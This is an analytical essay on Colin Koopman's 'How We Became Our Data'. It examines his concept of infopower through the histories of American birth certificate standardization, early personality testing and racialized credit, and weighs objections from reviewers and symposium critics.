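# Colin Koopman's Case Studies of Birth Certificates, Personality Tests and Redlining

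## What is Koopman trying to show, and why does he begin before computers?

*How We Became Our Data: A Genealogy of the Informational Person* is a 2019 book by Colin Koopman, an American philosopher at the University of Oregon. He uses a history of record-keeping in the United States from the 1910s to the 1930s to argue that the data on file about people today partly make up who they are. He calls such people informational persons, and he thinks nearly everyone has become one.

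Koopman argues that records help determine who people can be, whereas the ordinary view is that they only describe people. Bacchi (2022), in *A genealogy of data*, quotes the passage in which he calls data "constitutive parts of who we can be". His reason is that so much of what people can do now depends on their records. Banks block payments, colleges turn applicants away and guards close borders on the basis of a file, so a person whose papers burn is harmed, even though their date of birth stays the same. Koopman told the journalist David Marchese that he does not think people are "only data and nothing but data". But he also rejects the milder view in John Cheney-Lippold's *We Are Data* (2017) that data identities lie in layers on top of the real self. Koopman (2019), in *Information before information theory*, replies that they are true aspects of the self.

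Few would deny that records give people options and take them away, but this makes records part of the self only if who someone is includes what they can do and become. Koopman mostly takes this premise from his philosophical tradition without arguing for it, which leaves a gap in his argument. A reader who thinks of the self as something inner could accept all of his history and still say that bureaucracies only help or obstruct selves that already exist. His best evidence against this view is in the chapter on personality tests, where people come to think of themselves in the tests' categories.

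The book's subtitle calls it a genealogy, which for the French philosopher Michel Foucault meant a history of how people put together something that everyone now takes for granted, and how they could have done it otherwise. A genealogy starts from a worry in the present. Koopman said in an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019) that his worry was the aftermath of Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance, when public dismay faded into helplessness. He thinks people gave up because they had no concepts for the harm. Lorenzini (2020), in *How we became our data*, adds that a genealogist follows the many small events that together produced the present arrangement, rather than looking for a single origin, to show both how far the arrangement shapes people and that it could change. Koopman's choice of starting date therefore doesn't depend on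 finding the first record of its kind.

### Format, fastening and infopower

According to D'Cruz (2019), in *Colin Koopman, How We Became Our Data*, Koopman's model case is the form with checkboxes and blanks. A clinic's paper intake sheet, for example, might have a line for the name, a line for the date of birth, and two boxes marked "male" and "female". The format is the specification of which fields the sheet has and which answers count, and someone decided on it before any patient arrived.

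When a patient ticks "female" on a form that offers only two boxes, the staff then deal with her as an F, whatever else she might have wanted to tell them. They can also deal with her much faster, because a clerk can sort her file, send her to a ward and bill her without a conversation. Koopman calls these two effects together "fastening", a word he chose because it can mean both buttoning down and speeding up. He calls the power that people exercise when they format others as data "infopower". It need not involve a threat. A patient who fits neither box can tick one anyway, or leave both empty and have the receptionist hand the form back, but the form's designer already made the important choice by deciding which boxes to offer.

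In 1948 Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, published a measure of the information in a message that depends on which other messages could have come instead. For *n* equally likely options, the amount is log₂ *n* bits. With two boxes, a tick carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and with three it carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the clinic prints a single answer on every sheet, the amount is log₂ 1 = 0, and the staff learn nothing from it. When the options are not equally likely, the average amount is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the options, where *p* is the probability of each. If 98 patients in 100 tick the same one of two boxes, a tick carries only about 0.14 bits on average.

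In all of these calculations, the designer of the sheet has already fixed *n*. Nothing in the formula explains why there are two boxes rather than three, or why they have the labels they do. "Male or female" and "smoker or non-smoker" both come to 1 bit if the answers are evenly split. Koopman studies how the boxes and labels were chosen, which Shannon could treat as already settled.

Koopman presents infopower as an addition to three kinds of power that Foucault described. Sovereign power works through law, permission and prohibition, backed by force. Disciplinary power trains and normalises individual bodies through drill, observation and examination, as in schools and prisons. Biopower regulates the life of whole populations, for example through public health policy. In *Infopolitics, Biopolitics, Anatomopolitics*, Koopman (2018) gives infopower its own technique (formats), operation (fastening)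 and target (informational persons). He does not think it replaced the other three, and one record can serve several kinds of power at once. He grants that Foucault wrote about prison files and statistics, but says that in Foucault's cases the paperwork only assisted discipline or biopower.

The power of formats is hardest to distinguish from sovereign power. In a 2021 symposium on the website Syndicate, the political theorist Jennifer Forestal pointed out that some formats do in effect forbid. Until 2016, the Common Application, a form that many American colleges share, did not let applicants continue until they had selected "male" or "female". In August 2020, the University of Virginia required students to take a coronavirus test before returning, but the website for ordering one left some states off its list. Koopman answered that the two kinds of power work differently, because sovereign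 power ultimately rests on physical violence and a drop-down list does not. This separates them by their means, but a missing option and a ban have the same effect on the applicant, and the distinction is harder to apply where a law obliges people to fill in the form.

### Three histories

The contents list on the University of Chicago Press page for *How We Became Our Data* (2019) takes its labels from computing. "Inputs" is the chapter on documentary identity, 1913–1937, and deals mainly with the birth certificate. "Processes" covers psychological traits, 1917–1937, and the tests that turned them into scores. "Outputs" covers racialized credit, 1923–1937, when appraisers' entries about race were used in mortgage decisions. The labels follow the path of data through a system, in which officials enter people into the records, testers calculate from the entries, and lenders act on the results.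 They can't mark stages in time, because the three periods overlap almost entirely. No actual file in the book passes through all three record systems, which belonged to different professions.

Koopman told the Blog of the APA that he takes these cases as paradigmatic and that similar dynamics appear elsewhere, such as in credit reporting. His dates vary by a few years between publications, but this matters little because he is dating the period in which several practices settled, not a founding year.

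### Why not 1948?

The usual account starts later than Koopman's. Babintseva, a historian of science and technology at Purdue University, says the established narrative traces the information age to mid-century cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book, the year Shannon published his measure of information. Many histories of new media therefore begin with these two men.

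Koopman objects that what historians call information theory is really a theory of communication. Shannon titled his paper "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", and his problem was how to reproduce at one place a message selected at another. He later said at a Macy Conference on cybernetics that he had formed his model precisely for that problem. Wiener likewise treated information as the content of an exchange. Neither needed to ask how the content of messages came to be in a form that anyone could send because, in Koopman's reading, they had lived for decades among abstract, ready-made data and started from there.

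Koopman considers the objection that if a machine can read some data, the data are communicable by nature, and so a theory of communication covers everything worth covering. His counterexample is the abacus, which stores a number but cannot send it anywhere. The choice is slightly awkward because people do read an abacus, so he has to deny that reading is communication. He needed only the simpler point that somebody must decide on a form's fields before anybody can send a completed one.

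The point has political consequences. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas based his theory of democracy on free and undistorted discussion. Koopman argues that this kind of theory gives grounds to criticize a format only where it obstructs communication. It would give no grounds to criticize a two-box form that everyone transmits perfectly. He thinks debates about surveillance also start too late, because someone has to turn a person into data before anyone can track that data.

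Koopman's three histories show that Americans were formatting one another well before 1948, and that Shannon's and Wiener's theories do not explain the practice. They do not show that the paperwork led to the theories, though Koopman sometimes claims it did, writing that the interwar moment "resulted in the explosion of information theory after World War II". To support that claim he would need a line of influence, but the influences Shannon acknowledges at the start of his paper are Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, who worked on telegraph and telephone transmission in the 1920s. A historian of computing or telecommunications can still start in the 1940s without contradicting Koopman's three histories.

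### Why not earlier?

If paper records count, Koopman's starting point in the 1910s can look late. Chris Wiggins and Matthew L. Jones begin their history *How Data Happened* with the birth of modern statistics in the nineteenth century, according to The Nation (2023). Three record systems from that century make Koopman's date especially open to question. Lewis Tappan founded the Mercantile Agency in New York in 1841 to collect reports on merchants' creditworthiness, and by about 1860 such agencies were selling books that reduced each trader to a coded rating. In the early 1880s Alphonse Bertillon, a clerk in the Paris police, began filing the bodily measurements of arrested people on standard cards. For the 1890 United States census, clerks punched a card for every inhabitant, with holes in fixed positions for details such as age, sex and race, and Herman Hollerith's machines counted the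 cards.

Koopman does not deny that older records formatted people, but he argues that information then only supported other purposes in particular places. He says it became a power in its own right by crossing two thresholds. At the first, which he calls generalization, the techniques spread beyond the institutions they had served. At the second, universalization, officials could expect everyone to take part. He likes to illustrate the gap between idea and practice with the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who proposed in the late eighteenth century that everyone have a unique name tattooed on the wrist. Nobody built a system with that universal reach for more than a century.

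This deals well with the credit agencies and the police. A trader's rating fastened him by determining what he could buy on credit, but most people were not traders and had no rating. Bertillon's cards covered people under arrest. They also recorded bodies, a difference Koopman treats as significant. In *The Depth Conditions of Possibility*, Erkan (2020) quotes him contrasting earlier passports, which relied on photographs, signatures and fingerprints, with the Social Security number, which the federal government introduced in the 1930s and which refers to nothing beyond itself. By Koopman's account, more than 90 per cent of eligible workers had a number within six months, although farm labourers and domestic servants were not eligible.

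The census is the difficult case for Koopman's date because it reached nearly everyone in 1890. Koopman mentions it in a footnote, next to Social Security numbers, as an early "Big Data" project. Scale and reach alone therefore cannot account for his distinction. But census records did not follow people afterwards. Clerks tallied the cards, and nobody had to produce theirs to start a job or draw a pension. In Foucault's terms, the census belongs with biopower, the management of populations. Koopman's date holds up if the test is both that a record follows the person around and that nearly everyone has one. He supplies both parts, but relies on the second when he defends the date.

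Even by that test, the date is specific to the United States. Koopman notes that the country at first lagged behind Europe in registering births, but he says he focuses on it because the internet and social media later came from there. The three histories also meet the test to different degrees. By the mid-1930s most Americans could expect to need proof of birth, but far fewer had taken a personality test.

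Daniel W. Smith, another contributor to the Syndicate symposium, went much further back, to the tattoos, scars and circumcisions that marked people as members of a group. He also asked whether the interwar records look "informational" only in hindsight, as some older writers came to seem Kafkaesque only after Kafka. Koopman replied to other parts of Smith's comments but not to this question. It is a stronger objection to Koopman's vocabulary of inputs and outputs than to his account of the events, because the campaigners for birth registration knew they were building a system for proving who people were.

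### The "data episteme"

Koopman also makes a claim about knowledge in his period. He writes that people now live under a "data episteme", in which information is a sufficient basis for more information and data creates the need for data. Verena Erlenbusch-Anderson, also writing for Syndicate, gives the example of Social Security numbers. To get one, a person has to produce other identifying documents, which in turn depend on documents.

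D'Cruz finds the account of infopower compelling but does not accept this part. "Episteme" is Foucault's term for the historical conditions that determine which statements can count as true or false, and he insisted that a culture has only one at a time. A new episteme would mean a change in the conditions of all knowledge. Koopman's evidence is only that data shape how people produce knowledge in certain fields, a much smaller change. D'Cruz suspects that Koopman is using the word loosely, and complains that this makes it hard to tell how far he thinks knowledge has changed.

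Koopman's replies in Syndicate do not mention D'Cruz, but they are relevant to the objection. He tells Smith that philosophers should not presume that a single epistemic formation accounts for all of a field of rationality, since several always coexist. That rules out the strict sense of "episteme", yet in his answer to Erlenbusch-Anderson he lists "the data episteme" among the concepts his book establishes. D'Cruz's guess that he uses the word loosely looks right, and Koopman has not said what would make a way of handling data an episteme if it need not meet Foucault's standard.

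## How did the birth certificate become a record that almost every American has?

In 1900, registrars recorded only about half of American births, most of them in the Northeast, according to a post on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog about the historian Susan Pearson. By 1950 they recorded 97.8 per cent. These figures cover only newborns, so they do not measure how many adults could produce a certificate. A fifty-year-old in 1950 had about an even chance of having gone unregistered at birth.

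Officials argued for registering births for decades before most states did it well. Our Data Ourselves' *Birth Certificate Standardization*, a page on Koopman's project website, attributes the improvement to three techniques that had been missing: a standard form, a procedure for filing it, and an audit to find out how many babies the registrars had missed.

### The form and its route

The US Constitution leaves birth registration to the states, and in 1900 no two states used exactly the same form. In many places, clerks and churches wrote births into index books instead of on separate forms, so entries were easy to add but slow to find.

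The Census Bureau, which became permanent in 1902, could not order the states to change. In 1903 it joined the American Public Health Association in drafting a Model Law for state legislatures, and Congress passed a resolution encouraging them to adopt it. Pennsylvania was the first to do so, in 1905, according to Johannes Lenhard's review of Koopman's book for the Anthropology Book Forum. The Bureau also had some leverage, because its founding act required it to collect figures only from places whose records its director judged satisfactory.

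*Standard Forms of Power* (Koopman, Sheehey and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system worked. A midwife or doctor filled in the 33-item standard certificate, which the rules required them to take to the local registrar in person, not post. The registrar checked that it was correct and complete. On a fixed day each month, the local registrar sent all the original certificates to the state registrar and certified that no other births had occurred in the district. The drafters of the rules wanted districts small enough for the local registrar to know personally whether this was true.

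They also thought about storage. The certificate measured six inches by eight, with a one-inch margin for binding, and people could tell it from a death certificate at a glance by its shape. Five hundred certificates made a volume about two inches thick. According to the Bureau's pamphlet, 80,000 certificates (160 volumes) needed only a three-by-five-foot space.

The weak point was the registrar's monthly declaration. A registrar could check the certificates that came in, but had little way of noticing a birth that nobody had reported. Deaths were easier to track because a sexton could not bury anyone without a permit, and an official would not issue the permit until someone had registered the death. In 1908 the Census Bureau compared the requirements for birth and death records on eight points, and the only difference was that births had no equivalent permit. Local officials tried fining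 doctors, penalising registrars with incomplete files and appealing to new mothers, but they could not tell which of these worked without knowing how many births they were missing.

### Counting the missing babies

The Census Bureau had decided that knocking on every door to check how well registrars were recording births would be too expensive. The Children's Bureau, a federal agency founded in 1912, found a cheaper way. Its chief, Julia Lathrop, the first woman to head a federal agency, recruited volunteers through the General Federation of Women's Clubs. Starting in 1913, committees of volunteers filled in blank certificates for a certain number of babies in their own neighbourhoods, then looked for each baby in the local registrar's files. The Children's Bureau tabulated the results. The volunteers' certificates were meant for checking the registrars' work and did not register the babies.

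In 1915 Lathrop reported that 222 volunteer committees in 24 states had recorded 12,865 babies, of whom 3,415 were unregistered. About 73 per cent were registered, below the 90 per cent that the Census Bureau soon set as the standard for a satisfactory state.

This method gives an accurate rate for an area only if volunteers are as likely to find an unregistered baby as a registered one, and they probably were not. Clubwomen were looking in their own neighbourhoods, and a family too poor or remote to have a doctor was less likely both to register a birth and to live near a clubwoman. At the end of 1915 Cressy Wilbur, who had just left his post as the Census Bureau's chief statistician for vital records, said that only about half of American births were recorded. If he was right, the volunteers' 73 per cent was much too high for the country as a whole, and the Model Law had hardly raised the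 national rate since 1900.

The Census Bureau took over the audit in 1917. By then it had created the Birth Registration Area, a list of states that had shown they registered at least 90 per cent of births. Only 10 states reached that level in 1915. During the 1920s the American Child Health Association, whose president was Herbert Hoover, led a campaign to bring in the rest, and by 1933 all 48 states had qualified.

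The association published tables of infant deaths by city and made posters ranking cities by how many births they registered. One from 1920 described registering every birth as "the quickest and easiest way to reduce a high infant mortality rate". This was literally true, because the rate is the number of babies who die before their first birthday for every 1,000 born alive. Suppose a city has 2,000 births and 160 infant deaths in a year, a true rate of 80. Because of burial permits, the registrar hears of nearly all the deaths. If he hears of only 1,200 births, the published rate is 160 ÷ 1,200, or 133 per 1,000. Registering the other 800 births lowers it to 80, although just as many babies die. At the Bureau's 90 per cent standard, the published rate would be 89, which is still too high but close enough to be useful.

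### When did it happen?

Koopman and his colleagues date the period differently across their publications. The 2018 article covers 1903 to 1935. Koopman dates standardization from 1903 to 1933 in his article on information theory, while the chapter in the University of Chicago Press book covers 1913 to 1937. The dates differ because the accounts start and end with different events. The Model Law dates from 1903 and the first audit from 1913. The last state qualified in 1933. In 1935 the Census Bureau reorganized its vital statistics division to concentrate on analyzing the data, and its new chief statistician called birth registration an "accomplished fact". The chapter continues to 1937 because it also covers the first issue of Social Security numbers.

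The choice of starting date affects the argument a little. Starting in 1913 rather than 1903 means opening with a technique for checking data instead of a law, which suits a book about information. The book still says that the effort to standardize registration began in 1903.

England had done much of this earlier. *Reforming birth registration law in England and Wales?* dates the centralized civil system there to 1837, under an 1836 act, and says that an 1874 act made registration compulsory by legally requiring certain people to report each birth. If registering nearly everyone turns people into informational persons, the English may have become informational persons a generation or more before Americans did. To defend the later date as applying beyond the United States, Koopman would need to show that English certificates mattered less in everyday life, for instance because employers and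 schools seldom asked for them.

### What the certificate fixed

The 33 items included the child's full name, sex and place of birth, whether the child was legitimate, and the colour or race of the father. Some of these were obviously contentious. Others became contentious only when someone did not fit them, as with Jemma Cook, whose story opens Koopman's chapter. She was born in a car on the way to a Los Angeles hospital in 2017. California hospitals have to help register only babies born on their premises, so her parents waited more than a month for an appointment with the county. They had to prove, among other things, that she had been born alive, and bringing her to the appointment was enough to prove this. Her certificate lists "Automobile" in the field for the name of the hospital or facility where she was born.

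Names are Koopman's best example of something the form changed with little notice. Many people in the nineteenth century did not have a fixed first name and surname. The small Scottish town of Buckie had 25 men called George Cowie, and in 1885 an American lawyer wrote to the State Department to defend a client who wanted to spell his name differently on different documents. The federal government began a project to standardize Native American names in earnest in 1902, but it had failed by 1913. Koopman argues that over the next two decades various agencies achieved what that project could not, with little fuss, by requiring a standard name from anyone who wanted to take part in their programmes. A birth certificate gave each child a single two-part name that only a legal act could change.

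Once most people could prove their age, governments could also do things that had been impractical before. A ban on employing children under a certain age is hard to enforce if a parent can simply say that the child is older. Koopman and his colleagues draw on Pearson's history of the campaign against child labour to argue that legislators could take such bans seriously only when ordinary workers, not just the well-off, could be expected to have documents. By 1921 a health officer in Illinois was listing school admission, the military draft, inheritance and pensions among the certificate's other uses.

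Social Security later made much wider use of birth certificates. Its administrators regarded a certificate as the ideal proof of age for someone claiming a pension, although they knew that many of the first applicants had none. Lenhard reads Koopman as saying that this incentive finally made the certificate universal. That is more plausible for adults, who now had a reason to apply for what officials called "delayed registration". It can't be right for babies, because every state was already registering more than 90 per cent of births two years before Congress created Social Security in 1935.

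Koopman is struck that registering 90 per cent of births took thirty years, while the Social Security Board registered the same share of eligible workers within months. He takes this as a sign of how practised officials had become at turning people into data. They did have more practice, but the Board was also one federal agency acting under one federal law, while the campaigners for birth registration had to persuade 48 legislatures and then thousands of midwives and doctors.

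### Who was left out, and who was put in the wrong box

Lenhard complains that Koopman's chapter explains the technique better than the politics, which are the main subject of Pearson's *Birth Registration and the Administration of White Supremacy* (2022). She reports that births were less likely to be registered among rural Americans, people born outside hospitals, and Americans who were not white. Registration among Native Americans did not reach 90 per cent until after the Second World War. A state could still join the Birth Registration Area because the standard was an average. If a group accounts for 5 per cent of a state's births and half of that group's births go unregistered, the state's registration rate falls by only 2.5 percentage points.

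Whether a baby got a birth certificate depended partly on who attended the birth. According to Porchlight's excerpt from *Birth*, a popular book on childbirth, midwives attended 3 per cent of white births and 50 per cent of Black births in 1938. Black families therefore relied much more on midwives, rather than hospital staff, to file the paperwork.

Pearson calls the result a "double bind". People without a certificate struggled to prove a right to work, attend school or draw a pension, but people who were not white could lose rights because of what their certificates said. In 1936 Cyril Sunseri asked a court in New Orleans to annul his marriage to Verna Cassagne on the ground that she was "a person of color", since Louisiana did not allow interracial marriage. Cassagne said that the ancestor in question had been an Indian, and witnesses testified that people in the city had always regarded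 her and her mother as white. But her birth certificate said "colored", even though she was born in a white maternity ward. The courts annulled the marriage, and Pearson says the certificate ultimately decided the case, although Sunseri also produced other documents.

She argues that officials used certificates to create racial classifications as well as to record them. Registrars in Southern states refused to let certain families register babies as "white" or "Indian", which helped impose a Black-white division on communities of mixed descent. The federal Indian Office used registration to fit Native American kin into nuclear families so it could divide tribal land among them under American property law.

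Her account also complicates Koopman's emphasis on the form. Every American city and state that registered births asked about race from the start, largely because statisticians interested in racial science wanted the figures. For much of the nineteenth century, people often left the space blank. Connecticut's Secretary of State complained about this in 1850, and a Michigan official was still complaining in 1879. In the 1930s, an entry in that space helped to end a marriage. The main change by then was that nearly everyone had a certificate, and courts, schools and employers treated it as proof.

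### Does the case need infopower?

A 1908 Census Bureau pamphlet promoting birth registration gave three reasons for it, in what it called increasing order of importance: to track the population, to protect health, and to protect legal rights. The first two fit biopower and the third fits sovereign power, which raises the question of what is left for infopower to explain.

Koopman and his colleagues used only the two older concepts in their 2018 article. They borrowed a little-used term of Foucault's, *échangeur* or "exchanger", for something that connects two practices while leaving them distinct. Foucault's best-known example is the family, which brings legal rules into sexuality and desire into the arrangement of kinship and inheritance. An exchanger also makes each practice more durable and changes how it works. The birth certificate fits this description well, because health officers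 needed it to calculate infant mortality and courts needed it to settle inheritances, so each group had a reason to support a system that the other also used. The 1920 poster included both uses, with advice to parents on infant mortality followed by a warning that a baby's right to work and to inherit property might depend on registration.

The article explains the form, the registrars and the audit without the concept of infopower, except for a remark near the end that one of its authors explores the idea elsewhere. D'Cruz notes that Koopman concedes in the book that both older kinds of power were at work. Koopman nevertheless insists on a further layer of power, because the certificate attached each person to a set of data points around which later records could accumulate. He goes further in his Syndicate replies, where he cites the 2018 article to show that Foucault's concepts explain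 some aspects of what he studied, but says they "utterly fail" to explain many of its most important functions and effects.

The best evidence for this is the form's effects that neither health officers nor lawyers had asked for. Fixed two-part names are a fair example, and so is Jemma Cook's "Automobile". But the Census Bureau wrote in its 1903 pamphlet that "every detail called for by the standard certificate has a specific use", and most of the 33 items have an obvious legal or medical use. The form did have unplanned effects, but they are fairly few, and a law or a health programme can have unplanned effects too.

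Koopman's descriptions of people who do not fit a format are also in tension. In a passage of the book that Forestal quotes in the symposium, Koopman says a format differs from a sovereign's ban because someone who does not fit is only left to "try again or go its own way". Yet in his article on information theory he calls being undocumented "a truly debilitating political, social, and existential burden". Both can be true if the burden comes from the institutions that demand the document. In that case, much of the harm comes from laws about work, marriage and pensions, which are sovereign power in the ordinary sense. For example, Cassagne's certificate could not have ended her marriage without Louisiana's statute.

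In the same symposium, Erlenbusch-Anderson worries instead that Koopman separates infopower from Foucault's kinds of power mostly by definition, and so assumes that the older concepts apply to the early twentieth-century United States, which Foucault did not study. Koopman answers that he tested those concepts against the records, and the 2018 article shows him doing so for sovereign power and biopower. But the test supported the older concepts, so it does little to show that a new one is necessary.

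A later study by the same research group has a better example of a format with effects of its own. In *When data drive health*, Koopman, Jones and colleagues (2021) trace standardized medical data in the United States from public health in the 1920s to health insurance in the 1930s and 1940s, and then to hospitals and doctors' practices in the 1950s and 1960s. They argue that insurers' forms shaped later clinical records. This would help explain why American doctors now complain that electronic records serve billing better than care. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the physician Siddhartha Mukherjee wanted to know how many patients had developed blood clots, and a colleague told him that the records were hard to search for this. If the group is right about the history, doctors are working with fields that other people chose for a different purpose. By contrast, the people who designed the birth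 certificate and those who used it wanted much the same things.

A more modest version of infopower would fit the birth certificate better. Hasberg (2019), in *From Foucauldian Biopower to Infopower and Energopower*, compares Koopman with the anthropologist Dominic Boyer, who coined "energopower" for the political effects of fuel and electricity. Boyer uses his term to draw attention to those effects and does not claim to have found a separate form of power, whereas Koopman does claim this for infopower. Koopman's history of the birth certificate gives good reasons to look closely at forms, filing and audits, which historians of law or public health could easily overlook, but this case alone does not show that infopower is a separate form of power.

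## How did personality become something a test could measure?

Koopman's chapter on personality tests matters more for his claim that data are part of the self than his case study of birth certificates does. Someone who takes a personality test may come away thinking of themselves as an introvert, but few people think of themselves in terms of their birth certificate, even though it affects what they can prove. In the same chapter, Koopman makes his boldest historical claim, that in a sense nobody had a personality until psychologists began to measure it.

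### From patients to recruits

As D'Cruz summarizes it, Koopman's account begins with French "abnormal psychology" in the nineteenth century, passes through the Harvard psychologist William James, and ends with the American tests of 1917 to 1937. The French doctors were concerned with patients who seemed to have more than one personality. In 1876 Eugène Azam, a surgeon in Bordeaux, described a woman he called Félida X, who alternated between a gloomy state and a lively one. When gloomy, she remembered nothing of the lively periods. According to a review of Merve Emre's *The Personality Brokers* in The New York Review of Books, James wrote about "alternating" and "double" personality in the same clinical sense. While personality had this meaning, there was little reason to ask healthy people about theirs or to score it.

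The First World War gave psychologists a reason to test personality. The entry *Woodworth Personal Data Sheet* (2016) in the *Encyclopedia of Personality and Individual Differences* reports that about 800,000 British and 800,000 French soldiers had lasting trauma after bombardment. The American Psychological Association asked Robert Woodworth, a psychologist at Columbia, for a way to identify recruits likely to develop shell shock. He wrote 116 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you often frightened in the middle of the night?" He finished too late for the questionnaire to be used in the war and later adapted it for industry. His approach assumed that healthy men had the same tendency as patients, in varying degrees, so a psychologist could ask everyone the same questions and count the answers.

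The army did use intelligence tests during the war, and Koopman's chapter covers these too. Recruits who read English well took the Army Alpha, and the rest took the Army Beta, which used mazes, patterns and incomplete pictures. *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) reports that 483,469 men took the Beta between April 1918 and January 1919. Examiners added up the points from seven timed parts and converted the total into a grade from A to D−.

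The grade changed little for most men. Some officers ignored the grades, and others used them to spread high and low scorers evenly across units. The army discharged 0.5 per cent of the men it had tested and sent another 1.25 per cent to labour or remedial units, usually after a further individual test. In Koopman's terms, the army formatted these men but hardly fastened them, because few people acted on the data.

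Personality testing spread after the First World War. The Thurstone Personality Schedule and the Bernreuter Personality Inventory appeared around 1930, each with dozens of yes-or-no questions. In 1930 the psychologist Gordon Allport remarked that interest in personality had reached "astonishing proportions".

### How answers became a score

Allport and his brother Floyd made an early attempt to measure personality in *Personality Traits* (Allport and Allport, 1921). They listed intelligence and ten other traits, then tried to measure them in a class of 55 male students. One trait was "ascendance–submission", the tendency to dominate or yield when face to face with an equal.

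The Allports broke this trait down into a set of imagined situations. In one, the student is a life insurance salesman, and a famous financier tells him he will never succeed without more experience and confidence. The student wrote down what he would say or do, and the Allports sorted the replies into five kinds, each with its own weight.

| Reply to the financier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Carries on selling, undisturbed | +12 |
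| Defends himself | +6 |
| Thanks him for the criticism | −4 |
| Apologizes | −6 |
| Reacts emotionally, for example by leaving angrily | −10 |

To get the weights, they first divided the students into ascendant and submissive groups by their answers to the whole questionnaire. They then compared how often each group gave each reply. The +12 means that carrying on was twelve times as common among ascendant students as among submissive ones.

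Suppose three students each have a total of +3 from the other situations. The one who carries on selling finishes with +15, the one who thanks the financier with −1, and the one who storms out with −7. A tester can interpret these totals only by comparing them with other people's, so the Allports ranked the class from most to least ascendant. Testers also needed norms to interpret Woodworth's count. *Woodworth Psychoneurotic Inventory*, an undated online presentation that may not be reliable, gives the average as about 10 symptomatic answers out of 116 and treats 20 or more as grounds for suspecting instability.

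In the Allports' key, a student who storms out counts as more submissive than one who apologizes, which few people would guess from the definition of the trait. With only 55 students, the weights also rested on very few replies. For instance, if twelve ascendant students and one submissive student carried on selling, a second submissive student doing so would have cut the weight from 12 to 6. The method was partly circular too, since the same answers determined both the groups and the weights.

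To check the test, the Allports had three associates of each student rate him on the same traits. The ranking from these ratings correlated with the ranking from the test at 0.40, so the two shared about 16 per cent of their variation (0.40 squared). The Allports thought this good enough to justify more work, but said that three raters were too few. They also admitted that most of the tests they tried had failed, including those for extroversion and introversion.

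In his replies on Syndicate, Koopman calls a personality test a "pencil-and-paper informational machine" and describes people as "algorithmically scrutinized" by it. He uses "algorithm" to mean any stepwise procedure that calculates over data, whether or not a computer carries it out. Once a psychologist has set the scoring key, a clerk who knows no psychology can score the answers, and two careful clerks will get the same total. The Allports' test was only partly algorithmic, because someone had to judge whether a written reply was a defence or an apology. Yes-or-no inventories removed the need for that judgement. Robert Bernreuter applied several keys to the same 125 answers to produce separate scores for introversion, dominance and other traits.

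The scoring key makes this case different from the birth certificate, where the fields mostly determined what was recorded about a person. If the Allports had given an angry exit +10 instead of −10, the student who stormed out would have scored +13 with the same form and the same answers. Koopman argues in the symposium that people can often redesign a format when they could not redesign an algorithm, and that critics of data should therefore pay more attention to formats. That may be true of a drop-down menu and a large computer model, but it is less true of a paper test, whose key can fit on a page and is as easy to change as the questions.

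### Did people have personalities before the tests?

According to D'Cruz, Koopman holds that people could not understand themselves in terms like "extroversion" or "introversion" until test results had consolidated those categories. In the Syndicate symposium, Daniel W. Smith calls this a "radical claim" and compares it to the philosopher Arnold Davidson's argument that there were no perverts before nineteenth-century doctors had a concept of perversion. Koopman replied that he disagreed with nothing in Smith's summary.

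The claim could mean that the word was new, that a way of thinking about oneself was new, or that the traits themselves were new.

English speakers had used "personality" for the qualities that make someone distinctive since the late eighteenth century, according to The New York Review of Books. They also had many words for particular traits. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert published a list of 17,953 of them, which Smith describes as the human psyche "formatted into big data". But the words came from a dictionary, and some, such as "sagacious" and "sarcastic", had been in use for centuries, so the list mostly shows how much people could say about one another without a test.

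A change in how people thought about themselves is a more plausible explanation. The historian Warren Susman argued that Americans in the early twentieth century became less interested in character, which a person built through duty and self-discipline, and more interested in personality. But his evidence includes self-help manuals on poise and charm, which owed little to psychologists' questionnaires. The words "introvert" and "extrovert" came from the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung, whose *Psychological Types* appeared in 1921. The Allports praised the distinction that year, although they could not measure it.

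Isabel Briggs Myers, who later created the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, thought of herself in these terms without a test. Her mother discovered Jung in 1923. According to The New York Review of Books, Myers stayed with her parents around that time and began a diary whose title described her as "an Introvert Determined to Extravert". She published her test two decades later. Her family was unusual, but the diary is a counterexample to the claim that nobody could understand themselves this way before the tests had settled the categories.

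The tests could add a comparison with other people. Jung's readers could decide that they were introverts, but they could not find out that they were more introverted than 80 per cent of the people who had answered the same questions. That requires standard questions, a scoring key and norms. Tests also gave everyone a result, whereas many self-help writers treated personality as a special magnetism that some people had and others would have to work for. Koopman's claim is most convincing if it is about personality in this sense, as a set of measurable traits on which everyone has a position.

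The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking's idea of a looping effect can take this claim further: people change in response to how others classify them, and the change can then alter the classification. One of Hacking's main examples was multiple personality, the successor to Azam's diagnosis. As it spread in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, patients began to report many more personalities than the two or three that earlier doctors had described.

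There is good evidence that people adopt the labels personality tests give them. Users of the Myers-Briggs test put their four-letter types on dating profiles, and some credit the test with saving their marriages or leading them to new jobs. But about half of those who retake it get a different type. Someone can identify as an introvert, and even choose a job on that basis, without having become more introverted. William H. Whyte's *The Organization Man* (1956) included advice on how to cheat on employers' tests, and anyone who followed it would have changed their answers without changing their traits. The evidence supports the claim that the tests changed how people understand themselves, but not that they created new traits. Nearly all of it dates from after the period Koopman studies.

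In *Psychology by numbers*, the historian Chris Millard makes the stronger claim that what people "know" about their feelings changes the feelings themselves, as well as how people report them. That may well be right, but a questionnaire is a poor way to find out because it records only the reports.

A realist about personality would reply that some people were always bolder or more anxious than others, and that psychologists simply found ways to measure the differences. W. W. Norton's *Personality Data*, a textbook chapter, says that people's descriptions of themselves mostly match how others describe them. This suggests that the differences are real, but it doesn't show that the psychologists' categories are the best way to divide them. The Allports' raters, for example, worked from definitions the Allports supplied.

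The Army Beta supports the realist more clearly, at least on intelligence. Examiners told the men how to do each part but not what the test was for, so the men can hardly have been living up to a label. Warne and colleagues conclude that the test did measure intelligence. They were answering the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who had called it culturally biased and its conditions "Draconian". Their evidence came partly from giving the test to present-day college students.

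The realist reply is a good answer to the idea that tests created the traits, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim. Children differed in height before doctors had growth charts, but parents couldn't worry about a child being in the tenth percentile until the charts existed.

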